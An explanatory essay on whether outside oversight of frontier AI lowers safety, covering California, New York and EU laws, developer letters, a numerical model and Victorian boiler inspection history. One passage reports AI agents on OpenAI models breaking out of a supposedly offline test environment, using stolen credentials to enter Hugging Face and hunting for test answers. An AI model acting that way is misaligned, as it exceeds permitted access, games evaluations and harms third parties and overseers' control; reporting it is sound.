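# Would outside oversight of frontier AI lower safety standards?

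## What the claim says and what would make it true

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The models write software, reason about science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model might also escape its developer's control. Most of the leading developers have therefore published a safety framework, a plan for testing their models for severe risks and responding to the results. At first these plans were pure self-regulation, meaning standards that companies set and enforce on themselves, alone or through an industry body. Since 2025, California and the European Union have backed the plans with legal duties, and New York's follow in January 2027.

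Such duties are a kind of external oversight, which means rules, inspection, testing, audits or enforcement by a body that the developer does not control. Advocates expect oversight to make AI safer, but some developers, investors and commentators argue that it would make the most capable AI more dangerous.

### The forms of oversight

The mildest form of oversight is disclosure. The developer must publish its safety framework, or a report on each new model, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it wrote. Incident reporting requires the company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether the company has followed the law or its own framework. Illinois will require audits from the start of 2027, according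 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California adopted standards and a registry for AI auditors in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Testing before release lets outsiders examine the model itself. In the United States this testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An authority that also has the power to block release can act on a bad result even if the developer disagrees. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes and finds little agreement on mandatory outside testing and less on any duty to hold back a dangerous model.

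Under liability, by contrast, a company chooses its own precautions and is legally responsible for paying for the harm if they fail. Pre-harm enforcement instead lets an authority impose penalties or orders before anyone has suffered harm. The distinction matters for frontier AI because the harms that most worry legislators are so large that no company could pay for them afterwards.

Rules can also be either prescriptive or goal-setting. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a developer must take, such as keeping the means to shut a model down. A goal-setting rule specifies the result, such as avoiding an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and lets the developer choose the measures. Either kind creates a legal minimum, the lowest level of safety practice the law accepts. Safety practice here means what a developer does to prevent harm, not what it writes down.

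### Four measures and where they stand

Most of the argument has turned on four texts. One of them never became law.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the most demanding. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Fines on developers could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The Attorney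 General could also seek a court order without waiting for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that this makes the framework binding, because a company that breaks its own published commitments faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law can therefore be enforced before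 any harm occurs, but the company largely writes the standard it is held to, and outside audits remain optional.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan but gives developers less time to report an incident. They will have 72 hours, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registration portal is already open, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The legislature dropped a clause from an earlier version of the bill that would have barred the release of high-risk models.

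The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, manage serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. With some exceptions, signatories must bring in independent evaluators, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty working days with the model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine developers (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). It sent its first formal requests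 for information later that month. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. The closest bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally included broad preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

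### The claim, and three claims that resemble it

The claim is that a given external oversight measure backfires, meaning that safety practice ends up lower than it would have been without the measure. Comparing safety practice before and after the measure can therefore mislead. Suppose a developer's safety practice scores 8 out of 10 when a law passes and 7 two years later. If competition would have lowered the score to 5 by then without the law, the law raised safety by two points. A law can also backfire while safety practice improves, if a developer's score rises from 6 to 7 but would have reached 9 without the law.

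Every large developer in December 2026 is subject to some outside rules. For a new American statute, "without that measure" therefore realistically means under the existing mix of state law, European law and ordinary liability.

In public argument, the claim is rarely made alone. In 2024 Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote to California lawmakers that SB 1047 "will make the AI ecosystem less safe". In the same sentence, which the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduced, he also complained of damage to open-source models and start-ups, missing technical standards and fragmented regulation. These may all be good reasons to oppose a bill, but only the first is a claim that the bill would reduce safety.

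The claim that outside oversight would lower safety standards is most often made alongside the claim that regulation slows innovation. Regulation can slow innovation without making AI less safe. For example, a law that delayed every release by three months, and caused developers to spend that time testing, would slow the industry and make it safer. For the delay to reduce safety, something else would have to happen, such as a less careful rival taking the lead in the meantime.

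Another claim is that regulation favours large firms, because compliance costs are less of a burden for a company that already employs many lawyers. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made a version of this claim about inconsistent state rules in December 2026. A market with fewer firms may be worse for customers, but it could be safer or less safe depending on which firms leave, and average safety practice improves if the careless ones do.

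The claim that regulation achieves nothing is easier to confuse with the claim that it backfires. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". If no developer changes its conduct, such a law has merely failed to help. It backfires only if the false sense of security leads someone to relax a precaution. For example, a company might cancel a voluntary test, or a legislature might shelve a better bill.

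### What "lower" can mean

Even the exact version of the claim is ambiguous, because a law can move developers' safety levels in different directions. For example, five developers, A to E, might have safety levels of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on an invented ten-point scale when the legislature sets a legal minimum of 5. In one outcome, D and E rise to the minimum and nobody else changes. In another, D and E rise to 5 because they must, and A, B and C drop to 5 because they no longer see a reason to do more.

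| | Without the law | Only the laggards move | All settle at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Developer B | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Developer C | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Developer D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Developer E | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Weakest | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If only the laggards move, the mean rises from 5.8 to 6.6 and no developer is worse than before, so the law has worked on every reasonable reading. If all the developers settle at 5, the mean falls to 5.0 while the weakest developer rises from 2 to 5. A critic would then be right that the law lowered safety on average, and a supporter would be right that it removed the most careless conduct in the industry. More data about the five companies would not settle their disagreement, because it depends on where the danger comes from.

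If the risk comes mainly from the weakest developer, the lowest score matters most. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every available model and use whichever has the poorest safeguards. The care that A and B take offers little protection once E has released a model that can do the job. The lowest score is the same in both outcomes, so the leaders' drop from 9 and 8 to 5 adds almost no risk.

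Suppose the danger comes mainly from the most capable developer, because hazardous abilities appear there first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations after it had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. While only one company has such a model, its safety practices matter far more than the industry average. If that company is developer A, a fall from 9 to 5 is a serious loss, and the improvement at D and E does little to make up for it. If it is E, the same law is a clear gain. The answer therefore also depends on whether the most capable companies are the most careful, and they are not reliably so. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI had by then signed the EU Code. One incident is not enough to rank the companies, but it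 shows that a leading developer's models can cause serious trouble.

Legislators have disagreed about how far oversight should focus on the largest models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. The law he later signed, SB 53, nevertheless concentrates on the largest developers. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature justifies this focus by the risks of "the very most advanced" systems and concedes that companies behind the frontier may need legislation later. The EU sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and lets the AI Office add smaller models that it considers dangerous.

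### The argument in three premises

Whatever mechanism its proponents have in mind, the claim usually needs three things to be true.

**Practice is already above what the law would require.** If every developer were below the legal minimum, complying could only raise safety. There is decent evidence for this premise among the leading developers, at least where the law requires little. SB 53's findings describe published safety frameworks as an established voluntary practice of the major developers, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the statute codifies what large companies already claim to do. Companies may not do everything they claim. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is firmer evidence because it was an action rather than a written commitment, and CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it.

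But a company can exceed the legal minimum and still be unsafe. CSIS cites an assessment by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 percent. A leader with a score like that has less room to lower its standards than developer A. The premise also has to hold for particular companies, and according to the same findings in SB 53, not all developers report enough to protect the public.

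**For the claim to be true, the law must lead companies already above its minimum to lower their standards.** Otherwise, only companies below the minimum would change what they do. A legal minimum does not forbid anyone to exceed it, so proponents of the claim have to explain why a company that was doing more would stop. One possible explanation is crowding out, in which an outside rule, fine or payment weakens a person's or company's own motive to act well. Compliance work may also take engineers away from testing, or a company may promise less once it can be fined for breaking its promises. Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, could turn a weak official standard into the accepted one.

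Whether oversight lowers safety standards depends a good deal on how the rule is designed. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company that let its precautions slip below its rivals' would have weakened its legal defence. Such a rule gives leading developers some reason to keep their precautions similar, which might raise standards as easily as lower them.

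The worry about losing the lead to a careless rival fits this premise only loosely. If that happened, safety would suffer even if no developer changed its practices, because a less careful company would have become the most important one.

**The loss among the leaders exceeds the gain among the laggards.** In the example, developers A, B and C stand a total of 8 points above the minimum (4, 3 and 1), while D and E fall short of it by a total of 4 (1 and 3). Let *f* be the share of their surplus that the leaders give up, and *c* the share of their shortfall that the laggards make good. The mean falls when

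8*f* > 4*c*, that is, when *f* > *c*/2.

If the laggards comply fully, the average drops only if the leaders abandon more than half of their extra precautions. If the laggards go only halfway, anything over a quarter is enough. Poor enforcement therefore makes oversight more likely to backfire, provided that oversight still weakens the leaders' motives for taking extra precautions. The result also depends on where the danger comes from. If a point of safety at a leading developer prevents *w* times as much harm as a point at a laggard, oversight backfires when 8*wf* > 4*c*, where *f* is the share of their extra precautions that the leaders give up and *c* is the laggards' degree of compliance. With full compliance and *w* at 2, the leaders need to give up only a little over a quarter. With full compliance and *w* at one half, the laggards' improvement cannot be outweighed even if the leaders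 give up all their extra precautions.

The result also depends on which companies the law covers. If developer E is too small to be covered, the only gain left is D's single point, and the mean falls if the leaders lose more than an eighth of their surplus. The height of the minimum matters too. With a minimum of 3 instead of 5, the total shortfall shrinks to 1 point and the surplus grows to 15, so the mean falls once the leaders give up more than a fifteenth. With a minimum of 8, the shortfall is 12 and the surplus is 1, which leaves the leaders almost nothing to give up. A very low minimum might not affect a company at 9, and *f* would then be close to zero. But on the arithmetic alone, the claim is stronger against a weak, narrow law than against a demanding one, and CSIS finds that American legislators have moved steadily from demanding laws towards narrow disclosure duties.

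## What developers and their critics have said, 2023 to 2026

Developers have seldom claimed in writing that oversight would make AI more dangerous. Their letters and essays are mostly about cost, delay, inconsistent state laws and competition with China. When developers do make safety arguments, they tend to object to a particular clause, and the most careful of these arguments come from Anthropic, which was asking for regulation at the time.

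In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), argued that the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI too, so a company at the frontier was well placed to develop safety techniques and warn of what was coming. He also recommended a "testing and auditing regime", according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an essay critical of him in The American Conservative. A year later, Anthropic objected to a California bill that included audits.

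### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support SB 1047 if the legislature changed it. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement. At that stage, the bill required enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, created a state agency to issue guidance, and let the state sue a developer that fell short even if no harm had occurred.

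Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew what good practice was, and cited its own safety framework as evidence. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting it, and applying it to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models might "simply be wrong" about which measures prevent a catastrophe.

This does not yet show that the bill would have lowered safety. Anthropic predicted "ineffective and/or burdensome" requirements, but an ineffective requirement leaves a developer as safe as before unless it displaces something better. Later, in a list of minor amendments, Anthropic gave a stronger warning about a provision that called for precise, independently reproducible testing procedures. It compared safety frameworks to wet clay and wrote that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry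 in" to poor practices for the long term.

That warning would come true only if the law required worse procedures than companies would otherwise have developed, and if those procedures were hard to change once the law was in force. The first is plausible in a young field, and the second depends on who can revise the rules. An agency can usually rewrite its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency and leave the content of the plans to the companies.

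Two other items on the list concern safety directly. The first was a passage in the bill that could have been read as forbidding outsiders to test a model until someone had already tested it. The second was the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that the shorter deadline was more likely to distract the people handling an incident than to help.

How much a deadline distracts a company depends on what it has to send. A brief notice takes little time, while a full account of the causes could occupy the engineers who are still containing the problem. California later adopted the longer deadline for most incidents, and New York adopted the shorter one. From January 2027 the same companies will be subject to both, which should give some evidence of whether the shorter deadline interferes with their response to incidents.

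In the same letter, Anthropic said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it asked for developers to be held liable. Under its proposal, each developer would publish a safety plan of its own design. The state would act against a company that failed to carry out its plan or lied about it, and could still intervene if a catastrophe was imminent. If defects in a company's plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

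The liability proposal would give the people who know most about a model a reason to find the precautions that work. But Anthropic also recommended it to sceptics, on the grounds that they could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they did not believe in. A disaster with mass casualties would harm other people too. Liability does little to deter a developer that thinks such a disaster is impossible, and that developer may be the one that most needs deterring.

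By 21 August the legislature had accepted many of the amendments. Anthropic (2024) now told Governor Newsom, in a letter signed by Amodei, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei wrote that some companies still had no safety plan and that nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about their tests. He thought that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He still worried that auditors might check the wrong things and that the Attorney General might overuse court orders. He expected prescriptive rules to make more sense once practice had settled, perhaps in two or three years, as they already did for aircraft and cars.

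Amodei added that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the regulation of catastrophic risk altogether. This concern is more about later laws than about developers' behavior, and SB 1047's history gives it some support. The bill met heavy opposition and was vetoed, and the law that followed was much less demanding.

### Objections about cost, speed and national advantage

On the same day as Amodei's letter, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that regulating frontier AI was a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. Its only safety argument was that states competing with the federal government for scarce specialists would dilute the available expertise and leave the country less protected against threats such as biological weapons.

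That argument depends on the federal government addressing these risks. Amodei agreed that they might in theory be a federal responsibility, but he expected Congress not to act in time, and so far it has not.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Otherwise, he warned, the state might create a "CEQA for AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 was meant to protect the environment but became notorious for obstructing new housing. Lehane used the comparison to warn that California would lose its lead in AI, although it would also suit an argument that safety rules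 backfire.

Lehane's safety argument was that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason to want federal testing, but it does not show that a state disclosure law would do damage. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety", which amounts to saying that the rules would achieve nothing. Lehane also argued that Chinese companies would ignore California's laws and benefit from the burden on their American rivals. This would be a safety argument only if those companies take less care, which he did not try to show.

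Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025 for similar reasons. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the AI Act and would harm European business.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, came closer to a safety argument in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It objected that developers would have to vouch for a model before they understood its capabilities, although the purpose of testing is to discover them. It also complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. A fine for a missing document lowers safety only if writing the document takes people away from safety work, or if companies learn to put less in it. Anthropic supported SB 53. Albergotti reports that Anthropic thought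 the bill would formalise what leading companies already did, and that without it they might put growth ahead of safety.

Individual critics made a similar mix of claims. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, told KQED that he did not think SB 1047 would "make AI safer". The Nation (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that AI start-ups would "just die" without open-source models. The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a more serious safety objection in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, arguing that the bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist, under a regulator that would lack expertise and be open to political pressure.

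### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions

In June 2025 Amodei was still asking only for transparency. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises a newspaper article in which he called for a federal disclosure standard. He argued that the leading companies already published their safety policies, but that their incentive to do so might weaken as models became more powerful.

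By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a government with the power to block a release. In an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained the earlier caution about legislation. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early legislation was likely to create low-value duties and miss the real dangers. He said in a footnote that Anthropic had seen this happen under its own voluntary framework. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, items that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

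This is the most concrete version of the argument from any developer. It includes no breakdown, so an outsider cannot tell whether 95 percent is a measurement or a figure of speech. The experience also comes from self-regulation, so laws are not the only source of the problem. Amodei distinguishes the two because a company can revise its own list far more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. That freedom lets the company drop useless items, but it is dangerous if the company also drops expensive ones.

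Evidence of danger changed his mind, above all the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws. But such evidence does not show which precautions work, and uncertainty about that had been the objection in 2024. His proposal partly avoids this problem. The law would name four risks to test for (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and leave the testing to a government agency or government-authorised private evaluators. The company did not ask for protection from lawsuits in return. In its draft framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself give a developer immunity under state law.

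OpenAI moved in the same direction, but not as far. According to a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan OpenAI published in June 2026 would require a federal body to evaluate the most capable models. The body could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light the following month. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that it had meant to cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server, got online and used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for answers to the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that one of the models was a prototype that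 OpenAI never intended to release. A check just before public release would therefore have come too late to prevent the break-in.

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a reversal, since the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Diario TI calls it a change of emphasis, because Lehane's letter never named the bill and OpenAI had begun to speak well of state laws earlier in 2026. The June plan supports Diario TI's reading. The incident probably explains OpenAI's August requests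 better than it explains why the company had become more favourable to regulation.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Governments would help companies coordinate on safety standards, waiving antitrust law if necessary. Democracies would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Amodei argued that regulation was the most effective way to slow the pace because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate.

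The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow down, but others objected within hours. The table draws on The Irish Times, Thomas's reporting for Reuters, Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

| Speaker | Reason given | What it implies for safety |
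|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Competition and liability already give each company reason enough to act | New rules are unnecessary |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Companies hold a product back until the market would accept it | New rules are unnecessary |
| David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | Companies that want to slow down can do so without a law | New rules are unnecessary, and the request for them is suspect |
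| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption | Waiting for rules would delay safety work |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | A few dominant companies would write the standards for everyone | The wrong people would decide what is safe |
| John Cornyn, US senator | Competitors and foreign adversaries would not slow down | Other developers would gain ground |

Altman said in the same week that he would welcome consistent federal requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors. He also said he was very confident that the industry could develop AI safely.

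Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang claimed that companies already have sufficient reasons to be careful, not that oversight would lower safety. Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse agent to make it more secure. The delay shows that the incentive exists, but it is little evidence that the incentive is strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. Thomas notes that Meta had agreed a few weeks earlier to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its social networks to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. Liability can evidently be expensive, but in that case it came after the alleged harm.

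OpenAI's experience also counts against relying on the market. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards. It asks for shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. If cautious companies lose ground to rivals, competition does not reward caution as Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang suppose. The statement names no law or regulator that would enforce the standards.

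On the same day, Amodei went further than he had in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The legislation might also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic had already delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Some critics now said he was asking for too little, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

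### Opposing every actual bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Salib (2025) is puzzled that writers he admires oppose the targeted bills legislators propose, even though they argue that AI could soon cause disasters on a huge scale and accept the case for targeted regulation. The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which had 228 signatories, fits this pattern, endorsing "thoughtful regulation" that is grounded in evidence and makes AI safer but rejecting the bill.

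This is consistent if the bill really is bad, but some objections would apply to any bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the only charitable explanation he could find for many technology leaders' opposition was a fear that any concession to people worried about catastrophe would lead to far harsher rules. He pointed out that the same reasoning would count against any regulation of AI.

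A fair test of critics is whether they say what changes would make a bill acceptable and then support it once those changes are made. Anthropic does reasonably well on this test. It listed the amendments it wanted, became cautiously favorable after the legislature adopted many of them, and later backed laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It called for federal regulation in 2024 and endorsed some federal bills, but its 2026 plan would still have given the federal evaluator no power to stop a release.

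The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI, but not the way* is harsher, arguing that the industry welcomes only the regulation it has designed. Its main evidence is an accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to watch over AI development, and the text did not mention government oversight. President Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing".

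### Who gains from the argument

Each camp accuses the other of self-interest. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The American Conservative answers that strict rules would hurt newer companies more than Anthropic. It also objects to Amodei's choice of evaluators. One of them, METR, says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister.

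Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race, and concludes that Amodei should not be the one to set its pace.

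A speaker's interest is a reason to check an argument, but it does not refute the argument, and in this debate there are interests on both sides. Anthropic stood to gain from lighter duties when it warned about rigid rules in 2024, and it might gain from heavier ones now that it can afford them. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. A speaker's interest matters most when outsiders cannot check the evidence. Once companies have worked under a 72-hour deadline, anyone can examine whether it disrupts the handling of incidents, but only Anthropic knows how its staff used the hours they spent on compliance.

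### Six arguments that oversight lowers safety

The letters and statements contain six arguments besides those about cost, speed and national advantage. Some speakers make these six outright, and others come close to making them.

1. Outside approval makes companies feel less responsible for safety. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang insisted that each company is responsible for its own pace, though neither claimed that oversight would weaken that responsibility.
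2. Companies concentrate on what the rules list and miss other dangers. Amodei argues this from experience, and the complaint about the 72-hour deadline is a small instance of it.
3. The industry settles on an official standard below what the best companies would have reached. Anthropic came close to this when it warned of locking in poor practices.
4. Companies promise less once the law can punish them for breaking a promise. Amodei saw that a company could declare very weak practices, and the Chamber of Progress's complaint about fines for paperwork suggests a motive.
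5. Rules that bind some developers hand the lead to others who take less care. Lehane and Cornyn supplied the first half of this argument and left the second unproved.
6. The overseer lacks the knowledge or independence to judge what is safe. Ball said this of California's proposed regulator, and Gomez feared that the largest companies would write the standards themselves.

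## Does inspection take responsibility away from those who run the risk?

The argument that outside approval makes companies less careful is much older than AI. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the historian Peter Bartrip found that Victorian critics used it against almost every proposal to give government safety inspectors more power over mines, factories or railways. They argued that once an official had approved a machine, its owner would treat safety as the official's job. After an accident each could blame the other, and an owner who foresaw this would have less reason to take care.

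Even if all of that happened, inspection would make people less safe only if the owner's reduced care caused more harm than the inspector prevented. Parliament dealt with steam boilers, railways and ships in different ways, and the three histories give some idea of whether the critics were right.

### Steam boilers

In the early nineteenth century, British manufacturers began to run boilers at much higher pressures, often with untrained attendants. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, although part of the increase reflects better records and more boilers.

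In 1851 the engineer William Fairbairn suggested an inspection association under local or central government. By 1853 he had ruled out government involvement, and in 1855 he founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected its members' boilers for a fee. He hoped it would prevent explosions and remove any "pretence for Government inspection". Under its rules, inspectors only gave advice, which left responsibility with the owner. When commercial rivals began to sell inspection together with insurance, the association objected that insurance would make owners careless. By 1864 it had lost so much business to these rivals that it offered a financial guarantee, which Bartrip regards as effectively insurance.

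In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under the Board of Trade, the department that oversaw commerce and transport. The bill failed without a debate, and the following year the House of Commons appointed a committee to study the problem. Its chairman was also on the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 the Commons committee advised against compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible. It preferred to make owners easier to sue by requiring them to prove, after an explosion, that the cause was beyond their control. They would also no longer be able to avoid paying an injured worker by blaming a fellow worker.

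Engineers disagreed, and some changed their minds. In 1869 a committee of the British Association, a scientific society, expressed a "wholesome dread" of government interference in private business. Fairbairn was a member. Two years later the committee favoured compulsory periodic inspection, though the engineer Frederick Bramwell strongly dissented.

This argument came up in a Commons debate of the late 1870s, reported in *Boiler Explosions Resolution* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Charles Cameron predicted that government inspection would "inevitably remove the sense of responsibility" from boiler owners. Joseph Cowen called this an "ancient and common argument" that people had already used against inspecting mines, factories and ships. He said owners in those trades had, if anything, become more careful. The Home Secretary, Richard Cross, thought the country was not ready for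 government inspection of boilers, but he agreed that deaths from mine explosions had fallen steadily since inspection began, even though output had grown enormously. Neither Cowen nor Cross had figures that could separate the effect of inspection from that of better engineering.

Another opponent, Alexander Staveley Hill, made an argument that did not depend on owners becoming careless. Each inspector would want to report no accidents in his district, so he would insist on low pressures and old-fashioned designs. Boilers would then waste fuel, and about ten miners died for every million tons of coal mined. If inspection had halved the 75 deaths a year that the 1871 committee counted, boilers would have had to burn 3.75 million extra tons of coal a year to cancel that gain, or about 34 tons for each of the country's 110,000 or so boilers. Staveley Hill did not estimate how much fuel inspectors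 would waste. Thomas Burt, who had opened the debate, pointed out that the pressure in ships' boilers had risen from 10 pounds per square inch or less to over 100 since inspection began.

The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry and penalise negligent owners. The Act did not require inspection. The bill's sponsor, Hugh Mason, had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, and he hoped the prospect of an inquiry would persuade owners to have their boilers inspected voluntarily.

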